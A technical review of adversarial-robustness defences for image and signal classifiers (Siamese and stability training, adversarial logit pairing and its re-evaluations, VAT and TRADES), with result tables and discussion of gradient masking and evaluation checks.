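| Dataset | FGSM strength | Ordinary | Stability | Siamese | Adversarial training |
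|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 93.95% | 93.81% | 93.96% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 78.07% | 78.01% | 93.88% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 37.67% | 36.33% | 81.21% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 26.23% | 25.11% | 73.21% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20.92% | 20.25% | 65.98% | not tested |
| MNIST | 0 | 98.98% | 99.06% | 99.03% | 98.96% |
| MNIST | 5 | 97.09% | 97.47% | 97.26% | 97.80% |
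| MNIST | 10 | 91.53% | 93.30% | 92.76% | 95.57% |

On CIFAR-10, Siamese training raised accuracy at attack strength 10 by 45 points without lowering accuracy on clean images. Stability training did slightly worse than ordinary training at every strength. Zheng and colleagues had designed it for other distortions, as Wang, Gao and Qi acknowledge, so this result does not mean it failed at its intended purpose.

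On MNIST, Siamese training raised accuracy under attack by only 1.2 points, partly because the attack was mild and left little room for improvement. The ordinary network still classified 91.53% of the digits correctly. But Siamese training also recovered a smaller share of the lost accuracy than it did on CIFAR-10. There, FGSM at strength 10 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 73 points, and Siamese training recovered 62% of the loss. On MNIST the loss was 7.5 points, and Siamese training recovered 17% of it, compared with 24% for stability training and 54% for adversarial training. On the 10,000 test digits, the attack added a net 745 errors for the ordinary network, 627 after Siamese training, 576 after stability training and 339 after adversarial training.

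Wang, Gao and Qi report their largest gain on a dataset where they did not compare their method with adversarial training. They report almost no gain where the comparison includes a strong competitor. They explain that earlier forms of adversarial training did not work on networks with batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network using averages over a group of images, but they mention that a recent paper had described ways around this.

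They also report their own measure, the Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers (ARC), defined as the average size of the smallest change that fools the network. On CIFAR-10 it rises from 4.98 to 8.93. Each value equals the sum of the eleven accuracies for strengths 0 to 10 (for the ordinary network, 0.9395 + 0.7807 + … + 0.2092 = 4.98), so ARC summarises the FGSM results and is not separate evidence. It also has the same weakness as those results. If a better attack can fool the network with a smaller change, the true ARC is lower than reported.

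### Why FGSM cannot rule out gradient masking

Because FGSM takes a single full-sized step, its success depends on the gradient at the clean image still pointing the right way at the end of that step. A constructed example shows how badly this can fail. Take the linear classifier with weights wᵢ and add a tiny ripple to each pixel's contribution:

s(x) = Σ wᵢ · [xᵢ − sin(510π xᵢ) / (255π)]

Image files normally store each pixel as a whole number of brightness levels, n/255. At those values the sine is zero, so the new classifier gives every stored image exactly the same score as the old one. Between two levels the ripple changes the total score by at most 0.07. The slope for each pixel is

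wᵢ · [1 − 2cos(510π xᵢ)]

and at every stored image it equals −wᵢ, the exact opposite of the old slope. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 therefore moves every pixel the wrong way. For an image with a score of 1, it raises the score to 2.74 instead of lowering it to −0.74. Measured by FGSM, the classifier looks perfectly robust, although the same adversarial image still fools it. An attacker could find that image by averaging the slope over one brightness level, which gives back wᵢ, or by using an attack that needs no gradients.

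Real networks do not learn this exact function, and the results do not show that Siamese training produced anything like it. The example shows only that a network can reach high accuracy under FGSM without becoming more robust. Gradient masking is therefore an inference from how the test works, and the test cannot confirm or exclude it.

Several published figures give reason to doubt the CIFAR-10 gain. Wang, Gao and Qi also tested the ordinary network on images in which each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by ten levels. Accuracy fell only from 93.95% to 93.77%, a net loss of 18 images in 10,000. Training on random pairs with differences of that size would therefore rarely have exposed an error to correct, although the noise may have changed the network's features without changing the predicted class. Stability training also used random noise, and it produced no gain on this dataset.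 At a perturbation budget of 8, the Siamese-trained network kept 73% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 46% on CIFAR-10. The two figures are not comparable because Mądry and colleagues used stronger attacks, which may explain most of the difference.

On a more favourable reading, Siamese training could produce some real robustness. The original recipe for stability training changes only the final layers, so the features stay as they were. Siamese training penalises the features and so acts on all the earlier layers, where it could remove some of the sensitivity that an attacker exploits. The random perturbations in training may also have been larger than those in the test. However, these effects do not readily explain why Siamese training did worse than stability training on MNIST.

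There is no result for Siamese training under an iterated attack, so its accuracy of 65.98% is an upper limit on its robust accuracy at that budget, and the true figure could be far lower. The obvious next test would be PGD with several random starts, followed by an attack without gradients, such as Square Attack.

The defence was also only one part of *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Samples* (2017), a largely theoretical paper that appeared at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference. Its abstract gives the goal as taking theoretical steps towards understanding adversarial examples, rather than proposing a single method.

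### A later version for radio jamming

A classifier for drone communications uses the same design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Jamming Identification with Differential Transformer for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, trained a network to distinguish eight types of radio jamming so that a drone can choose a suitable countermeasure. The network, a transformer, takes a 40-by-40-pixel image showing how the signal's strength at each frequency changes over time. It divides the image into 100 patches and computes how they relate to one another.

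In what they call consistent training, two branches share all their parameters. The regular branch processes the whole picture. In the other branch, the program hides a random selection of patches and adds Gaussian noise to the features of the rest. The loss is

L = L_c + 0.2 · Σ|z₁ − z₂|² + 0.2 · Σ|p₁ − p₂|²

L_c is the cross-entropy with the correct label, z₁ and z₂ are the two branches' features, and p₁ and p₂ are their confidence vectors. The loss compares features, as in Siamese training, and outputs, as in stability training, while the label term prevents collapse. After training, only the regular branch is used.

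Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the branch with hidden patches as adversarially trained, but the patches and the noise are random. They avoid training on attacked examples because a network trained on one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to others. Hiding whole patches disturbs an image much more than slight pixel noise does. It may discourage the network from relying on a few small regions, but this is different from resisting a small change spread over the entire image.

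They tested a second method, randomised masking training, which has no consistency loss. It runs several branches, each with different patches hidden, and adds up their predictions. The table compares both methods with three earlier defences on the same base network. Attack strengths are again in units of 1/255.

| Method | Clean | FGSM 3 | FGSM 6 | FGSM 8 | FGSM 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 80.4% | 66.8% | 53.4% | 44.7% | 25.1% |
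| Feature denoising | 79.7% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 44.6% | 30.1% |
| Bit-plane feature consistency | 72.4% | 61.0% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 33.1% |
| Consistent training | 80.6% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Randomised masking training | 79.9% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 62.3% | 52.4% |

Consistent training did better than the three earlier defences at every attack strength and had the highest accuracy on clean signals. Randomised masking training did better still under attack, by 12 points at strength 14, so the agreement penalty was not the most effective part of the system. Some of that lead may come from the test. If the hidden patches change from one pass to the next, a gradient computed for one selection of patches may not work for another, so an attacker would need to average gradients over many selections.

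Wang, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's structure and weights and can use any type of attack, but they report results only for FGSM. Their comparison omits adversarial training and includes defensive distillation, which Wang, Gao and Qi had already described in 2016 as shown to be unsuccessful. The jamming results therefore leave open the same question as the CIFAR-10 results from nine years earlier, although PGD and AutoAttack had long been available when the jamming study was done.

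## Logit pairing and its re-evaluation

PGD is a stronger test than FGSM, but a short or badly tuned run can miss most of the adversarial examples around an image. Logit pairing is a well-documented case. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added penalties on the logits to the training loss, tested the networks with PGD and reported the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at the time. Later that year, two other groups ran PGD with more steps, larger steps or more starting points, and reduced the accuracy of several networks trained with logit pairing to close to zero.

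### Three penalties on the logits

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is consistency training in which an optimiser picks the perturbation. For each image xᵢ in a batch of m images, PGD finds an attacked copy x̃ᵢ. The training loss is

J + λ · (1/m) Σ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ)‖²

J is the adversarial training loss, here the cross-entropy on both clean and attacked images, and z(x) is the vector of logits. Kannan and colleagues argue that adversarial training teaches the network that an attacked picture of a cat shows a cat, but not that it resembles that particular cat more than any other. The pairing term adds this information. TRADES uses a similar formula but had a different outcome.

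Clean logit pairing (CLP) runs no attack. The program adds Gaussian noise to the training images, divides the batch into m/2 random pairs (i, j) and minimises

J_clean + λ · (2/m) Σ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(xⱼ)‖²

The two images in a CLP pair are unrelated and usually belong to different classes, so CLP is not consistency training, despite its name and formula. A network should make the same prediction for two copies of one cat image, but not for a cat and a dog. If the cat has logits (2, 0) and the dog (0, 2), both predictions are correct and the squared distance is 8. Halving all the logits reduces this to 2 without changing either prediction, but the distance reaches zero only when the network can no longer tell the two images apart. Kannan and colleagues included CLP to separate the effect of the penalty from that of matching the right images, and were surprised by how well it performed.

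They suspected that CLP worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they call logit squeezing. With a squared penalty, the loss is

J_clean + λ · (1/m) Σ ‖z(xᵢ)‖²

A short calculation supports their suspicion. For random pairs, the average squared distance between two logit vectors is twice the variance of the logits across the dataset, by the same identity that holds for two noise draws. The average squared length of a logit vector is that variance plus the squared length of the average logit vector. The two penalties therefore differ, apart from a factor of two, only in whether they pull the logits towards their average or towards zero.

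CLP and squeezing were attractive because they added almost no computation to training. Adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training, and the ImageNet runs took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics card each.

### The reported gains

The table gives the robust accuracy under PGD that Kannan and colleagues reported. Their adversarial training used clean and attacked images together. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

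| Dataset | Budget | Attack steps | Adversarial training | ALP | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76.5/255 | 40 | 93.2% | 96.4% | 86.4% (squeezing) |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 10 | 44.4% | 46.9% | 39.1% (CLP) |
| ImageNet | 16/255 | up to 10 | 3.9% | 27.9% | not reported |

The gain on ImageNet was 24 points, compared with two or three on the smaller datasets. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 72%. Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, in which the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and tries to make the network choose it. They were following a recommendation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, on the grounds that confusing two similar breeds of dog is not a meaningful failure.

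On MNIST, training with Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%. Kannan and colleagues took this as a hint that other simple changes to training might also help, but the gain could equally have meant that the attack was weak.

The attacks were too short to move a pixel across its full permitted range, which is twice as wide as the budget because the pixel can move up or down. On MNIST the range was 0.6 wide, but 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4. On ImageNet the range was 32/255 wide, and ten steps of the largest size tried could cover at most 20/255. An attack may succeed without moving every pixel to its limit, but these settings left little room to change direction along the way.

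### A longer attack on the released network

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. The evaluation program ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it stopped improving, for up to 1,000 steps.

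With the original budget of 16/255 and randomly chosen target classes, the network classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the target class. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. The attack stayed within the threat model that Kannan and colleagues had set, so a change in threat model cannot explain the failure.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane around individual test images to see why 20 attack steps had not been enough. One axis followed the sign of the gradient and the other a random pattern of plus and minus signs. The ALP network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than that of an ordinarily trained network, with a dip in the loss close around the image. Attacks on the ALP network needed more steps to converge, but at a perturbation size of 16/255 they reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy.

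They also criticised the training objective. In the version they analysed, the label loss covers only clean images, so the network is trained to match an attacked image's logits to those of the clean image but not to classify the attacked image correctly. Kannan and colleagues had also trained with targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues' formula maximises the label loss over all allowed perturbations, so a network that resists only targeted attacks is less robust than the formula requires.

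Engstrom and colleagues report that Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in the Kannan paper came from different, unreleased models. According to the code page for *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the attacked network was a 50-layer ResNet for 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, whereas the published 27.9% came from an Inception-type network. The 0.6% therefore does not directly replace the 27.9%, but it leaves little reason to trust the published figure.

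Two of the three authors, Kurakin and Goodfellow, seem to have accepted the wider criticism. They co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which cites both re-evaluations of logit pairing in a list of papers that exposed incorrect or incomplete tests. The guide also advises researchers to release the exact model they evaluated.

### More restarts and larger steps

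In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) objected that the first re-evaluation tested only one network, which is weak evidence against a method. They also pointed out that this network was trained with a label loss on clean images only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. They tested all three penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. They trained their own CLP and squeezing models because none were available.

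Mosbach and colleagues first searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly after every restart. On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels, and the strongest took 200 steps of 50 levels from 10,000 starting points. On the other two datasets, the strongest attack took 400 steps of 4 levels from 100 starting points. The perturbation budgets were 76.5/255 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other two datasets.

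| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 73.9% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ALP, released by Kannan and colleagues | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |

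CLP and squeezing failed on all three datasets. For CLP on MNIST, taking more and larger steps reduced accuracy to 29.1% with a single starting point, and restarts reduced it further. The last row shows a second ALP network from the original code release, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, which also failed.

The results for ALP depend on what else the training included. The next table shows accuracy under the strongest attack for networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained themselves, without and with the ALP term.

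| Images in the label loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.0% → 88.9% | 0.0% → 10.7% | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| Half clean, half attacked | 88.2% → 89.9% | 7.3% → 10.5% | 9.4% → 13.5% |
| Attacked only | 88.0% → 85.7% | 6.7% → 6.4% | 16.3% → 16.5% |

ALP improves robustness in some settings. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it produced about as much robustness as adversarial training even when the label loss covered only clean images, presumably because the pairing term still trains the network on attacked copies. When combined with adversarial training in which half the images were attacked, it added 1.7 to 4.1 points. When all the images in the label loss were attacked, it added only 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. The pairing term may partly make up for the clean half of the batch, which would explain why it helps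 so little when there is no clean half. All of these gains are far smaller than the 24 points reported for ImageNet.

The choice of training attack mattered more than pairing. With half the Tiny ImageNet images attacked and no pairing, switching from targeted to untargeted attacks during training raised robust accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9%, about twice the gain from ALP. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' earlier objection to targeted training. When all the images were attacked, however, the same switch lowered robust accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5% and clean accuracy to 19.6%.

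Mosbach and colleagues say it is still unclear whether even the extra points from ALP reflect real robustness or a remaining effect of the distorted loss surface.

### How a logit penalty can stall a gradient search

Cross-entropy always falls when the correct logit grows, so ordinary training keeps pushing that logit up. With a penalty on the size of the logits, the total loss is lowest at finite values. For example, with ten classes and a squared squeezing penalty with λ = 0.5, the loss for one image is lowest when the correct logit is 0.79 and each of the other nine is −0.09. The prediction is then still correct, but the confidence in the correct class is only 0.21.

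Training thus pushes the network to produce the same small logits for every image of a class and every noisy copy of those images. The easiest way to do that is to make the output nearly flat around each training image. PGD in its usual form uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so flatness alone would not stop it unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero. But on a nearly flat surface, small irregularities can determine the signs, which then may not point towards the nearest misclassified input.

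Neither penalty acts on the rest of the permitted region. Random noise almost never moves an image far in the directions an attacker would choose, so the loss can still rise steeply in those directions. The adversarial examples remain, but the gradient that would have led an attack to them is gone or misleading.

Training with ALP can lower the pairing loss without making the network robust. The loss is small when the attacked copy has the same logits as the clean one. This happens when the network resists the attack, but also when a ten-step attack gets stuck and returns a harmless image. Adversarial training has the same problem, which is one reason to use a strong attack during training.

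The measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces and found many local maxima around images for CLP and squeezing, but they did not derive these maxima from the penalties. A strange surface also does not prove that a network is weak. Their MNIST network trained with ALP and a clean label loss kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, even though its surface had a local maximum at the input image itself.

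A constructed example with two classes shows how a search can stall. Suppose that moving t brightness levels along the attack's path gives the loss

L(t) = 0.1 + 0.02t + 0.3 sin²(πt/20)

The loss rises overall, with a bump every 20 levels. The classifier is wrong once the loss passes 0.693, because its confidence in the correct class is then below one half. PGD with steps of 2.55 levels starts at t = 0 and reaches 10.2 after four steps. The fifth step takes it past the top of the first bump, to 12.75. The loss falls with t there, so the next step goes back to 10.2, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. The loss stays near 0.60 and the prediction stays correct whether PGD runs for 40 steps or 40,000.

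A single step of 50 levels reaches a loss of 1.4, where the classifier is wrong. Small steps also succeed if they start a little beyond the first bump, anywhere between about 19 levels and the budget of 76.5. An image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions instead of one, and a random start seldom lies far along the direction that leads to an error. This would explain why CLP needed so many restarts. The extra dimensions also help the attacker, because a long enough search can often go around a bump. That may be why more steps were enough to defeat the released ALP network.

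### Checks that would have exposed the problem

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already listed five warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with gradients, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget does not make the attack more successful, and an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. The example above shows the first sign, since one FGSM step of 76.5 levels would succeed where PGD stalls. Carlini and colleagues turned such signs into a longer checklist. The table gives the checks most relevant to logit pairing.

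| Check | Warning sign | Result for logit pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy keeps falling | Released ALP network: a significant fall between 20 and 100 steps |
| Vary the step size | Accuracy depends heavily on the setting | CLP on MNIST: 62.4% with the default, 29.1% with larger and more steps |
| Restart from random points | More restarts keep finding errors | CLP on MNIST: 29.1% with one start, 4.1% with 10,000 |
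| Run a gradient-free attack | It beats the gradient attack | CLP on MNIST: 6.1% under Square Attack, 62.4% under default PGD |
| Raise the budget | Accuracy levels off above zero | Released ALP network: 0.1% at 16/255 once the attack had converged |

Increasing the number of attack steps is the first check because it is easy to do. Carlini and colleagues note that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so stopping a test early has no benefit. They advise doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. In the constructed example, however, doubling would not have changed the success rate, and the attack would have appeared to converge.

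Restarts deal with that case, though the number needed can be large. If one run fools the network on a given image with probability q, then at least one of r runs fools it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r. For q = 0.001, ten restarts succeed about 1% of the time and 10,000 almost always. Carlini and colleagues mention that using at least ten starting points had proved effective in earlier work, but ten would have been too few for such an image. Mosbach and colleagues found that, for some MNIST images, the attack fooled the CLP network only from a good starting point.

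Ten thousand restarts of 200 steps mean up to two million gradients per image. Mosbach and colleagues published their models on a code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, and invited other researchers to find attacks that needed less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) describes one, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, which changes square blocks of pixels at random and uses only the network's outputs. On MNIST, one run with at most 20,000 queries cut accuracy to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for logit squeezing. The logit squeezing figure was lower than PGD had reached with all its restarts. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack cut accuracy to 0.2% for CLP and 7.2% for logit squeezing, but PGD with restarts was slightly stronger.

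Some gradient-free attacks would not have been enough to expose the weakness. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the slope from random probes, and the CLP network on MNIST still had 44.8% accuracy. The black-box test in the original paper did not expose it either. Kannan and colleagues transferred adversarial examples from a separately trained network, and the MNIST network with squeezing classified 96.8% of them correctly, against 86.4% under white-box PGD. A sound defence would also be expected to do better on the transferred examples. Square Attack is a harder test because it queries the defended network itself.

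The budget check measures accuracy as the attacker is allowed larger changes to each pixel. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit, the attacker can replace a cat with a dog, so accuracy must fall to zero. If measured accuracy levels off above zero as the limit grows, the attack has failed, however good the defence is. Wang, Gao and Qi stopped at 10/255 in their 2016 tests of Siamese training, which is too small a limit for this check to reveal anything.

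*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a defence that passes all five checks. Accuracy was 76.81% under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps. Attacks transferred from another network were weaker, leaving 70.13%. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 16, 32 and 64/255, accuracy fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and it reached 0% with a far larger budget. For images on which PGD had failed, 100,000 random samples within the budget produced no errors. AutoAttack still reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39.43%, so a defence can pass these checks even when its reported accuracy is several points too high.

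*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree, which fits these results better than a yes or no. Logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 lost most of its apparent robustness to one well-tuned run of PGD, breaking CLP on MNIST took thousands of restarts, and adversarially trained networks lost a few points to the same treatment. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could satisfy every item on it. They still expect evaluators to try an adaptive attack, starting by asking why existing attacks might fail against the defence.

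## Virtual adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial logit pairing creates its attacked copy by raising the label loss. An alternative that needs no label is to search for the nearby input on which the network's prediction differs most from its prediction on the original. Virtual adversarial training (2017) used this search to lower error rates on clean images when labels are scarce, and TRADES (2019) used it as a defence. When other researchers attacked the TRADES CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was only about three points lower than originally reported.

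### A search that needs no label

In virtual adversarial training (VAT), which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, describe, an optimiser looks for the perturbation r that changes the confidence vector p most, within a Euclidean length ε:

r* = argmax KL(p(x), p(x + r)) over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε

The training loss is

label loss + α · average of KL(p(x), p(x + r*))

The average covers both labelled and unlabelled images. The method is called "virtual" because it uses the network's current prediction in place of the missing label. The weight update treats p(x) as a fixed target and moves only the prediction for the perturbed copy towards it.

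An ordinary gradient attack cannot start this search. At r = 0 the two outputs are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore use the curvature. For small r,

KL(p(x), p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The divergence rises fastest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. For CIFAR-10, H has 3,072 rows and columns, and finding its eigenvectors directly for every image would take far too long. Power iteration approximates the one that matters:

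1. Draw a random vector d of length 1.
2. Move the image by ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, and compute the gradient of the divergence there, which is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then set r* = εd.

Each pass stretches the component of d along the leading eigenvector more than the other components. One pass was enough in practice. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 14.18% with one pass, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second largest, and warn that this may not hold for every dataset and model.

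The small number of classes also helps. Ten confidences that sum to one have nine free values, so H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions lies almost entirely in directions that have no effect on the output at this order, and a single multiplication by H removes its components in those directions. Suppose the only non-zero eigenvalues are 2 and 1, and a random d has 1/3,072 of its squared length along each of their directions. Then dᵀHd is about 0.001. One pass raises it to 1.8 and a second raises it to 1.94, close to the maximum of 2.

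Random noise penalises only the average of the 3,072 eigenvalues, while VAT penalises the largest, which is at least 341 times as big.

### Chosen directions against random ones

Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random perturbation training, which uses the same loss but skips the power iteration. The table gives error rates on clean test images. The methods in each row use the same network design.

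| Dataset | Labelled images | No consistency loss | Random perturbation | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 100 | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The choice of perturbation direction matters apart from its effect on gradient noise. Random directions make the gradient of the consistency loss up to three times noisier on MNIST, which could have explained VAT's advantage over random perturbation training. But when Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradient over nine random perturbations per update and tuned the penalty's weight, random perturbation training still did worse than VAT with one perturbation and an untuned weight.

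These error rates don't measure robustness. The one robustness test used perturbations from VAT's own search, computed on a network trained with VAT and on one trained without it. The VAT network made far fewer errors on both sets when the perturbations had a length of about 1. This result is encouraging, but the search takes essentially one gradient step, so the test has the same weakness as the FGSM results for Siamese training. The perturbation size that worked best for learning was also much larger than the small perturbations allowed to an attacker, and on CIFAR-10 it left images "on the verge of total corruption".

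### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin their account of TRADES with a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. In Croce and Hein's measurements on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The TRADES network's natural error was about two points higher, at 15.1%, and its boundary error was about eleven points lower, at 31.8%.

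A toy example shows that natural and robust error can conflict. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that has learned the strips makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each. However, the attacker in this example changes the correct answer by moving the input. Researchers working with photographs choose budgets meant to leave the class unchanged, so the example does not prove that the conflict is unavoidable on images.

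### The bound and what it assumes

For two classes with labels y = +1 or −1 and a classifier that predicts the sign of a score f(x), Zhang and colleagues prove that

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

R_rob is the robust error, and R*_nat is the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. The surrogate loss φ is a smooth or piecewise-linear replacement for the error count, such as the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). R_φ is the average of φ on clean inputs, and R*_φ is the lowest possible average. The function ψ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity. The maximum is over every x′ within ε of x.

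The theorem requires φ to be non-negative, φ(0) to be at least 1, and φ to be "classification-calibrated", meaning that a classifier that minimises it predicts the more likely class. The theorem then holds for every data distribution, every measurable f and every λ above zero.

The last term of the bound is a consistency loss that doesn't use labels. If some x′ within the allowed distance of x has a different predicted class from x, the two scores have opposite signs and their product is negative, so φ is at least 1 for the usual losses. Each such image x therefore adds at least 1 to the average, and every other image adds at least 0, so the average is at least the boundary error.

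A second theorem shows that the two sides of the bound can be arbitrarily close for some data distribution, so no better bound of this form can hold for all distributions. On real data, the bound can be loose. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MNIST images of 1s and 3s and describe the difference between the two sides as very small. With λ = 3, the robust error was 0.59% and the right-hand side was 0.59 percentage points higher, which is small in absolute terms but makes the bound twice as large as the error.

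The bound also concerns the true maximum, which PGD only approximates, so TRADES comes with no certified radius.

### The objective and the training loop

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy and leave out ψ⁻¹. In the form that later papers use, the objective is

min over θ of E[ CE(p(x), y) + β · max KL(p(x), p(x′)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label, and β equals 1/λ. The original uses a cross-entropy between the two confidence vectors instead of the KL divergence. The two terms differ by the entropy of p(x), which does not depend on x′, so the search for x′ is the same with either.

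The training loop for CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. As in VAT, the gradient would be zero without this small displacement.
3. Compute the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the copy, and move every pixel by 0.007 in the direction that raises it.
4. Move any pixel that has strayed more than 0.031 from its original value back to that limit.
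5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the copy has taken ten steps.
6. Add the label loss on the clean image to β times the disagreement, and average over the batch.
7. Update the weights to lower this average, then take the next batch.

Ten steps of 0.007 can move a pixel across its full permitted range of 0.062. The search adds ten gradient computations to each update, whereas VAT normally adds one.

### What β trades

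A larger β gives disagreement more weight relative to errors on clean images. Training can reduce disagreement by moving the network's decision boundary away from the training images, but this may require misclassifying some of them. The table gives the results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with the errors split as above.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
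|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

The trade-off worsens as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and reduces clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the digits are easier to separate.

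### Accuracy as claimed and as re-measured

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Zhang and colleagues used a larger network, a wide ResNet, and also trained it with several earlier methods. The next table gives its accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

| Training method | How it chooses the perturbed copy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | Gaussian noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
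| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | PGD on the label loss | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | PGD on the disagreement | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | PGD on the disagreement | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Stability training and TRADES both apply the label loss to the clean image and penalise disagreement between that image and a nearby copy. Stability training perturbs the copy at random, and the trained model classified almost no test images correctly under attack. TRADES uses an optimiser to choose the perturbation, and its model classified more than half of them correctly. This comparison comes closest to a direct test of what choosing the perturbation achieves, though the penalty weights may also differ.

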